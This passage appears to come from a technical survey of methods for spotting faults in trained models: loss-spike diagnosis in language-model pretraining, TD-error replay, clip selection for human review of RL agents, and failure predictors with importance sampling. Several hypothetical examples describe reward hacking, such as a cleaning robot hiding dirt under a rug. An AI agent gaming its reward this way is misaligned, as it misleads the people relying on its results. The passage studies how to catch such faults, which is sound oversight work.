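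In a test run they had set up to spike quickly, the OLMo 2 developers kept the data the same but replaced the rule for setting the model's random starting weights. The loss spikes disappeared, and the share of steps with extreme gradients fell from 0.40% to 0.03%.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a clearer case of faulty data. It traces two loss spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated through a whole sequence. It also reports 16 regular dips in the loss during each phase of training. The data came in 16 equal parts, with duplicate documents at about the same place in each. The dips did no measurable harm, but they show that unusually low loss can also be a sign of faulty data.

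### Models that trained on the same batches

*K2-Horizon* contains a useful natural experiment. Its 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models saw the same batches at every step, and so did its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. If the text alone caused spikes, each pair should have had similar numbers of them. These are the counts for the final training runs, leaving out stretches that the developers later discarded:

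| Models with identical batches | Loss spikes |
|---|---|
| 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters | 225 and 30 |
| 7 billion and 32 billion parameters | 403 and 100 |

Most spikes in the smaller models occurred on batches where the larger models did not spike. The models in each pair differ in both size and settings, so the counts don't show which difference was responsible. If both models in a pair spiked at the same step, that step's batch would be a much better candidate for reading.

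Restarting training from 40 steps before a loss spike can't show whether the text or the state of the model caused it, even if the spike recurs, because the restart repeats the text and nearly the same model state. In the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The developers restarted it from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next four steps. But when they went back to step 196,000 and trained forward again, the model passed the same point without a spike. The problem recurred later in the run, including near step 200,520, where the program restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a longer rollback got past it.

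The jump was also too large to come from the loss on a few bad documents alone. Loss figures for language models usually use natural logarithms, and in that unit a model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. One sequence of pure gibberish in a batch of 4,100 would therefore raise the average by less than 0.003. An average of 18 is far worse than random guessing, so the model itself must have been giving extreme predictions, though a few bad documents could have helped to trigger the jump.

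### Causes outside the data

Several recent studies trace loss spikes to Adam, the most common optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights). Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With a common setting, this average takes about 1,000 steps to adapt. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) examined seven spikes in a small language model. Before each one, the average had been shrinking steadily, which made the updates larger until they overshot. Making the average adapt faster reduced the spikes. *COPUS* describes a related delay when developers increase the batch size. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but the average still reflects the old gradients, so the updates are too large for a few steps.

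Chen and colleagues tested whether removing suspicious data helps with loss spikes. They trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at deliberately high learning rates, so the spikes may differ from those in ordinary training. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the large spikes, but the model learned less well. Skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring the optimiser to its earlier state only delayed the next spikes. Making the scale of the normalisation layers trainable greatly reduced the spikes in five pairs of runs with the same random seeds.

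They also looked for the worst single prediction on held-out text at the peak of one spike. It came in a passage about a war commemoration that would have looked normal to a human reader. The model had to complete the word "Commandery", and the loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced the preceding token, "Command", with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7.

Another kind of failure in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from rounding. A language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so the probabilities should stay the same if all the scores drift upwards together. But computers often store the scores as 16-bit numbers, which have wider gaps between them at larger values. Between 512 and 1,024, the format they used can represent only multiples of 4. Scores of 600 and 601.5 both become 600, although the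 second token should be about 4.5 times as probable as the first. Runs with lower precision in the model's last layer failed earlier, while all five runs with 32-bit numbers there stayed stable. The loss in the failed runs looked normal for a long time and then rose without recovering.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that loss spikes occurred in a chemistry model under several different shuffles of the training data. They didn't occur in models with fewer than ten layers, and a much lower learning rate prevented them. Hardware faults can also cause spikes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), deliberately introduced computing faults sometimes caused small, brief spikes that looked just like normal ones.

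*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, attributes loss spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. When the Ling developers detect a spike, they cancel the update and randomly put the same data back into later batches. They report that this improved training, which would be surprising if most of the batches that caused spikes contained harmful text.

### Deciding whether to read the batch

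These results suggest checking the optimiser before asking people to read any training text. A recent change in batch size or learning rate is a likely cause, as is steady growth in the model's output scores. If neither explains the spike, developers can train on the same batches again from a checkpoint several thousand steps earlier, or check whether another model trained on them also had a spike. A spike that disappears in these tests depended at least partly on the state of the model, so removing the text will probably only delay the next one. A spike that recurs in a different model, or moves with the text when the data is reshuffled, suggests that the data is responsible. Spikes or dips at regular intervals that match the arrangement of the data files suggest the same.

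Reading a few sequences takes much less work than retraining a large model, so it can still make sense to read some before running those tests. In a batch of 4,100 sequences, a reviewer might read the 20 with the highest loss, 20 chosen at random, and 20 random ones from a batch that didn't spike. Repeated text is easy to predict and may have a low loss, so a simple search for repeated tokens should also cover the whole batch. The search should include the preceding batches too, because the harmful update may have happened before the loss jumped. In the OLMo project, large gradients often came before the loss spikes, and in the largest K2-Horizon model, gradients grew during the last ten steps before a spike.

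Explaining every loss spike would still leave most faults in the data undiscovered, because a false statement or a wrong solution hardly changes a loss averaged over 33.5 million tokens. The model can also develop serious problems without a spike. During later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, its scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by about 28 and 15 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss.

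## Agent debugging: value errors and the moments shown to people

A loss compares a model's prediction with a stored answer. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no stored answers, but its value function makes a prediction at every step, and the TD error measures how far off that prediction was. Developers already use TD errors to choose which experiences an agent should learn from again. Researchers choosing video clips for people to watch have mostly used the value function instead to find moments when the choice of action matters most.

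### Replaying the steps with the largest errors

Many agents store their recent experience as transitions and train on them repeatedly. Each transition consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. In a standard Atari set-up, the memory holds the last million transitions, and the agent trains on random samples from it, using each transition about eight times. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) made transitions with large TD errors more likely to be sampled.

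The simplest version always replays the transition with the largest error. It has a weakness that would also affect human reviewers. To save computing time, the system updates a transition's stored error only when it replays that transition, so most of the stored errors are out of date. The simple version also keeps returning to a small part of the memory. Schaul and colleagues therefore draw transitions at random with unequal chances. The probability of drawing transition i is

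P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

Here δᵢ is the TD error and ε is a small constant that gives every transition some chance of being drawn. The exponent α controls how strongly the rule favours large errors. At α = 0 the draw is uniform, and at 0.6, the value used for this version, a transition with ten times the error is drawn about four times as often. Another version uses the error's rank instead of its size, so that a few extreme errors can't dominate.

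Because this draw over-represents large errors, each training update gets a weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the memory. When β is 1, a transition four times as likely as average to be drawn counts a quarter as much. Reviewers who chose episodes this way could use the same weights to estimate how common faults are.

Prioritised replay improved the original Atari algorithm's scores on 41 of 49 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median score rose from 48% to 106%. With a stronger algorithm and 57 games, the median rose from 111% to 128%, and learning was about twice as fast. The method is still commonly taught. For example, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes it and its use in Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the original algorithm.

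These experiments measured game scores, so they don't show how many faults a person would find among the replayed transitions. A reviewer would also need to choose between errors recorded during training and errors recalculated with the final value function. If an agent discovered an exploit early in training, the error was probably large at the time but may be close to zero when recalculated. The replay memory overwrites a transition's error at each replay, so developers who want to find the first use of an exploit would have to log errors as they occur.

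### Large rewards and rare outcomes

Large TD errors tend to occur where rewards are large. Kumar and Nagaraj (2022), in *Introspective Experience Replay*, show this with an agent that moves at random along a row of 40 cells. It earns 1 for reaching the goal in the last cell, loses 2 in a trap near the start, and gets nothing elsewhere. The largest errors occur at the goal, the trap and the cells next to them. They also found that reward size and TD error size correlate strongly in Ant, a simulation of a four-legged robot.

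The size of a TD error depends partly on the scale of the rewards. If a value function is wrong by 10%, the error is 0.1 when the return is 1 and 10 when the return is 100. In a task with very uneven rewards, a reviewer who ranks steps by TD error may therefore get much the same list as one who ranks them by reward, which needs no value function. Schaul and colleagues limited rewards and errors to between −1 and 1 in their Atari experiments, so their results provide little evidence about this problem.

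In the row of cells, always choosing the largest errors left out some of the cells between the start and the goal, so the agent never learned the whole route. Kumar and Nagaraj instead find the steps with the largest errors and train on the steps just before them. Across 13 environments, this method performed best in 11, while prioritised replay performed best in none. Training on the steps after each surprise worked much worse. People reviewing an agent would probably also benefit from seeing what led up to a surprise, since the reward often arrives some time after the action that earned it.

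Large errors also tend to accompany rare outcomes. In *Curiosity-Driven Experience Prioritization via Density Estimation*, Zhao and Tresp (2019) trained simulated robot arms and hands to move objects. They fitted a statistical model to the objects' paths and used it to score how unusual each path was. Halfway through training, this score had an average correlation of 0.7 with the TD error, so rarity accounted for about half of the variation in error. Zhao and Tresp take this as proof that rare paths are more valuable for learning, but the correlation alone can't establish that. The score is also based on the object's movement, and an unusual movement isn't necessarily a fault.

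Their comparison of training methods provides better evidence. Favouring unusual paths gave higher final success rates than uniform replay on all six tasks, although on one it needed slightly more samples to reach a given level. Prioritising by TD error was less consistent. It raised the success rate from 39% to 67% when the arm had to pick up and place an object, but lowered it from 76% to 66% when the arm had to slide one. Success rates on the other four tasks changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Prioritising by TD error also made training on the arm tasks about five times slower, while favouring unusual paths added only about 20% to training time. Reviewers would avoid most of this slowdown, because they could calculate the errors once instead of updating them throughout training.

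*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, August 2026) describes TD error as noisy and unstable in continuous control, where an agent chooses quantities such as the force on a joint. It cites earlier work showing that small changes in an action or observation can greatly change the value estimate, even for transitions the agent has learned well. For agents that see only camera images, the paper replaces TD error with the sum of two measures, which are how badly a compressed copy of the image matches the original and how badly a set of models predicted what would come next. It reports faster learning on five simulated tasks. But both measures would stay high for an image full of random specks, which nothing can compress well or predict.

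### Randomness that stays surprising

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it may watch for ever, because experience never makes the next image predictable.

The same thing can happen with TD error. Suppose the office-cleaning robot from the first section ends some of its attempts at a door that is randomly locked half the time. It earns 1 if the door is open and nothing if it is locked. The best possible estimate just before it tries the door is 0.5, so even a perfect value function gives a TD error of +0.5 or −0.5. If 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts reach the door and no other step has an error above 0.4, a reviewer who inspects the 200 attempts with the largest errors will see only attempts that end at the door.

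Averaging the signed errors can help here. Across 2,000 visits, the positive and negative errors at the door nearly cancel, so their average is within about 0.02 of zero. If the value function consistently overestimated some other situation by 0.3, the errors there would average −0.3. Averaging works only when the agent has visited similar situations many times, so it can't distinguish a rare fault from a single unlucky outcome.

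Schaul and colleagues discuss this problem of unlearnable transitions and suggest prioritising each transition by how much its error has changed since its last replay. At the door, the size of the error stays at 0.5, so the change is zero and the priority falls. In their preliminary experiments, using the change in error did no better than using the error itself, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the Atari games contained very little randomness. The reducible loss of Mindermann and colleagues also discounts errors that more training wouldn't remove, though it needs a second model.

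"Prioritized Experience Replay" also tried giving positive errors more priority than negative ones, on the grounds that an outcome can be worse than expected in many ways but better in only one. The results were inconclusive. Positive errors may still deserve more attention from a reviewer looking for newly discovered exploits.

### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Some researchers use a value function to choose short clips that help people judge an agent. They need a slightly different estimate from V(s). Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation as

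I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are taken over the available actions. Importance is high when the best action is much better than the worst.

Suppose the robot is at the top of a staircase. It estimates a return of 0.9 for turning away, 0.8 for stopping and 0.1 for driving forward, so the importance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The robot turns away, collects no reward yet, and still expects 0.9 afterwards. With γ at 1, the TD error is zero. The table adds two other situations:

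| Situation | Estimated return for each action | Importance | TD error that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stairs | Turn away 0.9, stop 0.8, drive forward 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Dirt beside a rug | Sweep it under the rug 0.95, put it in the bin 0.93, leave it 0.1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Empty corridor, just before a wheel jams | Keep left 0.62, keep right 0.60, slow down 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.52 |

Importance measures how much is at stake in a choice, while TD error measures how wrong the prediction was. The wheel jam has a large TD error but almost no importance. Hiding dirt under the rug has high importance, but it produces no TD error because the value function has learned to expect the reward. A reviewer using importance could therefore find this kind of reward hacking long after its TD error has disappeared.

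HIGHLIGHTS runs the trained agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important situations the agent meets. It shows the viewer each one in a 40-step clip, with about 10 of those steps coming after the important moment. A minimum gap between selected situations prevents the clips from overlapping.

The five clips can still be nearly identical if the most important situations all look alike. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. If the summary contains a staircase with an importance of 0.8 and a rug with 0.5, the basic rule would replace the rug with a second staircase with 0.7, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the rug because the new staircase is less important than the first.

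Other researchers measure stakes differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the highest one. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, use a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-highest Q-value. Both formulas change the results for the robot:

| Situation | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
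|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stairs | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dirt beside a rug | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Empty corridor | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Subtracting the second-best value makes the rug look no more important than the corridor, because the robot's expected return is almost the same for hiding the dirt as for binning it. Amir and Amir point out a different weakness in the original formula. When an agent has many possible actions, the worst one may be something it would never consider, and a large gap is then weak evidence that the state matters. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) similarly notes that the definition of importance varies between environments because the available actions differ.

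Huang and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no value function. They train the policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as it can, so its choices are predictable only when they matter. They call a situation critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy. Uncertainty sampling instead chooses the items with the highest entropy, but in this kind of agent, high entropy often just means that several actions are equally good.

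### Whether the clips help people

Amir and Amir tested their clips with three agents that played a version of Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus each time they picked the better agent.

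The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips of a game. The second, with 48 people, added the diversity variant and left out the first clips. The table shows how much each method multiplied the odds of a correct choice:

| Comparison | Participants | Odds of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.1 times as high |
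| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.4 times as high |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 48 | 3.1 times as high |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.2 times as high |

For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would raise that to 78%. The first clips did so badly partly because the best agent took more risks early in the game and so looked reckless. Random clips were a much stronger baseline. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

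Diversity helped most with the two weaker agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. For that pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Many participants explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other pairs.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they understood the agents. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't realise what a short summary leaves out.

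Huang and colleagues tested whether clips help people decide when to take over from an agent. Their main study used two policies for a simulated car. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640, so people could learn little from the crash rates alone, but the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies through ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of continuous driving. To avoid repetition, the researchers grouped the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

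Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in particular situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. When asked directly about trust, the group that saw critical states rated the better policy higher, but the difference was not significant. That group was also less inclined to take control of either car, so the clips made people trust even the worse policy more.

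Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) compared several criteria for choosing which moments to show people in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their system records how often an agent visits each situation, how consistently it acts there, and how its value estimates rise and fall. It also looks for sequences in which the agent gets through a difficult situation and reaches its goal. Participants watched clips, chosen this way, of agents with different abilities playing a video game, and judged what each agent could do.

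Showing people only the agent's good moments or only its bad ones gave them wrong expectations. A mixture of situations it visited often and ones it visited rarely gave them a more accurate picture of its general ability. The sequences also gave an accurate picture of its strategy in a short time.

### Clips of two agents disagreeing

HIGHLIGHTS can make two agents look alike, because competent agents often behave similarly in the most important situations. Amitai and Amir therefore look for situations where the agents would act differently:

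1. Run one agent through the game and ask at each step what the other would do.
2. When they choose different actions, let the second agent continue separately for 5 or 10 steps, then return it to where they diverged.
3. Compare the situations the two agents have reached, using the sum of both agents' value estimates, which are first put on a common scale. The larger the difference, the more important the disagreement.
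4. Swap the agents' roles and repeat.

Waiting a few steps helps remove disagreements that don't matter. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, each with a low estimate for the other's choice, but both soon end up in the same place.

In the first study, 74 people tried to choose the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Each person saw either clips of disagreements between the agents or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. People who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. Some people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips called the best agent indecisive because of a single clip in which it hopped back and forth between logs.

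In the second study, 45 people judged which of two cars prioritized a trait such as speed or keeping its distance more. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair of cars. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that difference to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed one car only in the bottom lane. Neither method was clearly better for the other pair.

Neither study included random clips. Disagreement clips showed both agents on the screen at once, whereas HIGHLIGHTS used a separate video for each, so the improvement in Frogger may come partly from the side-by-side view. Showing random moments side by side would help separate the effect of the view from the effect of choosing moments where the agents disagree. Disagreement clips could still help developers see what changed between two versions of the same agent.

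### A written summary as the alternative

A language model can read descriptions of many whole episodes, while a person can watch only a few clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes per agent into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise each agent's behaviour. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of 20 short clips. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. One went efficiently towards the key and door, one could see only nearby cells, and one acted at random.

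Of the 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But when people had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, the two methods didn't differ significantly on any of the three questions, and people did better than chance with both. As in the Pac-Man study, people's opinions of a summary didn't closely match how well they did with it.

Six researchers in reinforcement learning also watched about two minutes of video of some of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the points these experts made, and they judged about 82% of the model's points to be correct, counting partial matches as half. One claim, that an agent often checked for walls beside it, matched nothing the experts had seen. With a language model writing the summaries, reviewers would not have to choose clips, but they would still need to watch some episodes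 to check the summaries.

### When the value function is wrong

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates, so if the agent has learned its task badly, the chosen clips may also be misleading. Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may fail to identify situations that people would consider important. In their first experiment, participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the strongest agent. The weaker agents' less accurate Q-values may explain this, though those agents also had fewer skills to show.

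Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a situation that the agent wrongly treats as critical, such as an empty pedestrian crossing where a car is determined to stop. Viewers can see this error in the clip, and two of the worse driving policy's critical states were of this kind. A false negative is a situation that the agent should treat as critical but doesn't, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing. The summary then has no clip of it, so viewers have to notice the omission.

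A preliminary study with 72 people tested how viewers respond to these mistakes. Participants saw one of five hand-picked sets of critical states from the game Pong, or were told only that the agent won 95% of its games. Showing the agent taking a wrong action in a critical state significantly reduced their trust. False positives and false negatives did not, although there was weak evidence that people who saw sets with these errors were more inclined to take control. Pong is simple enough that viewers may have assumed the agent could handle the situations missing from the set.

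Importance, like TD error, also misses faults that the reward ignores, such as the broken vase in the first section. The robot may expect the same return whether it drives around the vase or through it. If its other options are about as good, the moment has almost no importance. A more accurate value function would not help, because it would still predict the same incomplete reward.

Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents, so that a summary doesn't depend on one agent's judgement. This could help with mistakes caused by too little training. It wouldn't help with the vase, because agents trained on the same reward would all ignore it. Random clips could show the vase breaking if it happened often enough. A rule based on unusual movements of objects, like Zhao and Tresp's, could also show it.

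### Whether value error has chosen what people see

None of these user studies chose clips by value error. According to Admoni and colleagues, earlier work chose them by importance, diversity, how often the agent visits a situation, and how well the clips allow someone to reconstruct the policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) takes the last approach, choosing examples from which a model of the viewer could predict what the agent would do elsewhere. The field is small. Of the 49 representative papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), only three summarise behaviour by selecting transitions.

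The closest method uses uncertainty about values. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) trains one ensemble to estimate Q-values from all the recorded behaviour and another from only the clips in a candidate summary, then compares how much each ensemble's members disagree about other situations. If the second ensemble's members disagree much more, the clips leave out a lot about how the agent values its actions. This comparison measures how informative a summary is, not whether the agent's predictions came true.

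The existing studies also don't show whether value error helps people find faults, because most of them asked people to compare agents or predict when one would need help. A direct test could plant three faults in a game agent: a rare failure, a familiar exploit and damage that the reward ignores. Separate groups would watch the same number of clips, chosen by TD error, by importance or at random, then report any faults they saw. TD error should work best for finding the rare failure and importance for finding the exploit, while random clips may be the only ones to show the damage.

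## Rare failures of trained agents: a failure predictor against random testing

A reviewer can find a rare failure in recorded behaviour only if the recording contains one. With a well-trained agent, that can take more testing than its developers can run. If an agent fails in 1 of every 110,000 episodes, they need about 330,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They could instead concentrate tests on starting situations where the agent seems most likely to fail.

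In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a failure predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. It estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. This makes it a value function for an imaginary opponent that receives a reward of 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise.

### Three ways to find a failure

In the first task, the agent drove a simulated car around a randomly generated track described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the second, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet from a random standing pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester controls the starting conditions but not the randomness that follows, so the same conditions can lead to a failure in one episode and a success in the next.

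Uesato and colleagues compared three ways of searching for a failure:

1. **Random search** draws starts from the task's usual distribution.
2. **Replay of earlier failures** returns to the starts from which the agent failed during training, beginning with the most recent. It tests the finished agent, whereas the replay by TD error in the previous section trains an unfinished one. If no stored start produces a failure, the search continues at random.
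3. **The learned predictor** draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and estimates the failure probability for each. The agent runs only from the start with the highest estimate, and the search then draws a new batch.

They tested five agents per task. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median agent and, in brackets, for the easiest and hardest agents to catch out:

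| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replay of earlier failures | No failures found by replay | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Learned predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the median driving agent, random search took 2.7 hours on average to find a crash, and the predictor took 1.1 minutes. Including the 5 minutes needed to train it, the predictor was still 27 times faster. On the humanoid task, random search took 77 hours, and the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training.

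The median lift was 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. These figures depend somewhat on how many candidates the predictor ranks. With a tenth as many candidates, the median search took 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid, still far fewer than random search needed.

Replay takes almost no effort to set up, but it can fail completely. The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the stored tracks could occur in the test, and none of those produced a crash. One humanoid agent had learned to handle every start on its list, although it still fell from others.

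A high lift in this experiment means the search finds its first failure quickly, but the results don't show how many different faults it would find. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the failure probabilities were known exactly, the fastest search would test the start most likely to lead to failure over and over.

### Why the predictor needs weaker agents

Testing the finished humanoid agents and recording where they fail would yield far too few failures to train a failure predictor. The agents trained for roughly 300,000 episodes, and the median one failed once in 110,000, so testing it for as long as it had trained would produce about three failures.

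Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training logs already contain those failures. The predictor learns from these logs to predict whether an episode ended in failure, given its starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. Uesato and colleagues left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very frequently, and used the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

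The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are far too high. Suppose an early version of the car crashes on 20% of tracks with sharp bends and 2% of tracks with gentle ones, while the final version crashes on 0.2% and 0.02%. A predictor trained only on the early version would overestimate the final version's crash rates a hundredfold, but it would still rank the tracks correctly by risk, which is enough for the search. It would also have had a hundred times as many crashes per episode to learn from.

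### When earlier failures mislead

That argument assumes that the weaker versions fail in the same kinds of situation as the final one. If late training fixed the failures on sharp bends but introduced new ones on long straights, the predictor would keep selecting sharp bends.

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested the method on a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. In the harder of two scenarios, part of the road had different friction. Random search took 22,252 episodes to find each failure and the predictor took 36, averaged over 100 failures. The agent had trained for only 15,000 episodes, so random testing for that many episodes would often have found no failures.

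Despite these averages, the predictor's quality varied widely with the training process. Vardhan and Sztipanovits say this is because agents don't improve steadily. If an agent gets worse for a while and then recovers, many of the recorded failures come from behaviour it no longer has. Limiting how much the policy could change at each update helped only a little. The humanoid agents also became less reliable at some points in training, so the latest version of an agent isn't necessarily the safest.

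Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a statistical model to the starts of earlier failures and drew new tests from it. This took 4 episodes per failure in the harder scenario but 3,991 in the simpler one, where the predictor took 6. Alternating between the two methods, and updating the statistical model with failures that the predictor found, took 5 and 3 episodes respectively. Neither method was reliably better than the other, so using both seems sensible when tests need few resources.

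### How a biased sample can give an unbiased failure rate

Testers can use weights like those in prioritised replay to estimate an agent's ordinary failure rate from tests that a failure predictor chose. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and f(x) the probability that the agent fails there. The true failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

Suppose the testers draw situations with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) doesn't change the sum:

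p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

This is now an average over situations drawn from Q, with each failure probability multiplied by the weight P(x)/Q(x). The testers can therefore run n tests, record cᵢ as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

The method is called importance sampling. Its estimate equals the true rate on average even if Q is based on a poor predictor, but the estimate is then less precise.

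Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in a risky 1% of situations and never fails in the rest, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The testers can run 1,000 tests, and they draw half from the risky 1% and half from the other 99%. Risky situations are then 50 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

| | Uniform testing | Half the tests from the risky 1% |
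|---|---|---|
| Expected tests in risky situations | 10 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average estimate of the failure rate | 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.1% | 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 0.100 | 0.014 |

Without the weights, the second set of tests would give an estimated failure rate of 5%. With them, both methods estimate the failure rate correctly on average, but uniform testing finds no failures 37% of the time. Uniform testing would need about 53,000 tests to match the precision of the biased sample.

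### Situations the tests never reach

The derivation doesn't hold if the agent can fail in a situation where Q(x) is zero. Suppose the testers draw all 1,000 tests from the risky 1%. The standard error falls to 0.009 points, which looks even better. But suppose the agent also always fails in a hidden group that makes up 0.1% of all situations and lies outside the risky 1%. The true failure rate is then 0.2%, while the estimate stays close to 0.1%. More tests would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

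Giving every situation some chance of selection removes the bias, but a small chance may not help much. If the testers draw 99% of their tests from the risky group and spread 1% over all situations, a set of 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of including a situation from the hidden group. When it does, that single failure has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but 99 times out of 100 it would be about half the true rate.

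The even split does better. About 40% of the time, at least one of the 500 tests outside the risky group reaches the hidden group. A single failure there has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate to roughly 0.3%, so the testers would at least know that the predictor had missed something.

### Estimating the rate takes more tests than finding a failure

Uesato and colleagues also worked out how strongly the tests should favour risky situations. The variance of the estimate is

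(1/n) × (Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p²)

This is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). A start with a 1% failure rate should therefore get 10 times as many tests as an equally common start with a 0.01% failure rate, even though failure is 100 times as likely. The testers don't know f(x), so they use the predictor's estimate instead. They draw a start from the usual distribution, keep it with a probability equal to the square root of that estimate, and run the agent only from the starts they keep.

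To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, this method needed 750 driving tests, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 tests and random testing needed 510,000. The method therefore reduced the number of tests by factors of about 14 and 34, much less than the factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding one failure. The reduction is smaller because an accurate estimate has to include all the common kinds of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure.

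Better estimates can also help developers choose between versions of an agent. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

If the predictor underestimates the likelihood of some failures, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. Predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate failure, so Uesato and colleagues expect them to have less of this problem. As a safeguard, they suggest also running random tests alongside those chosen using the predictor, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone.

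### Active statistical inference

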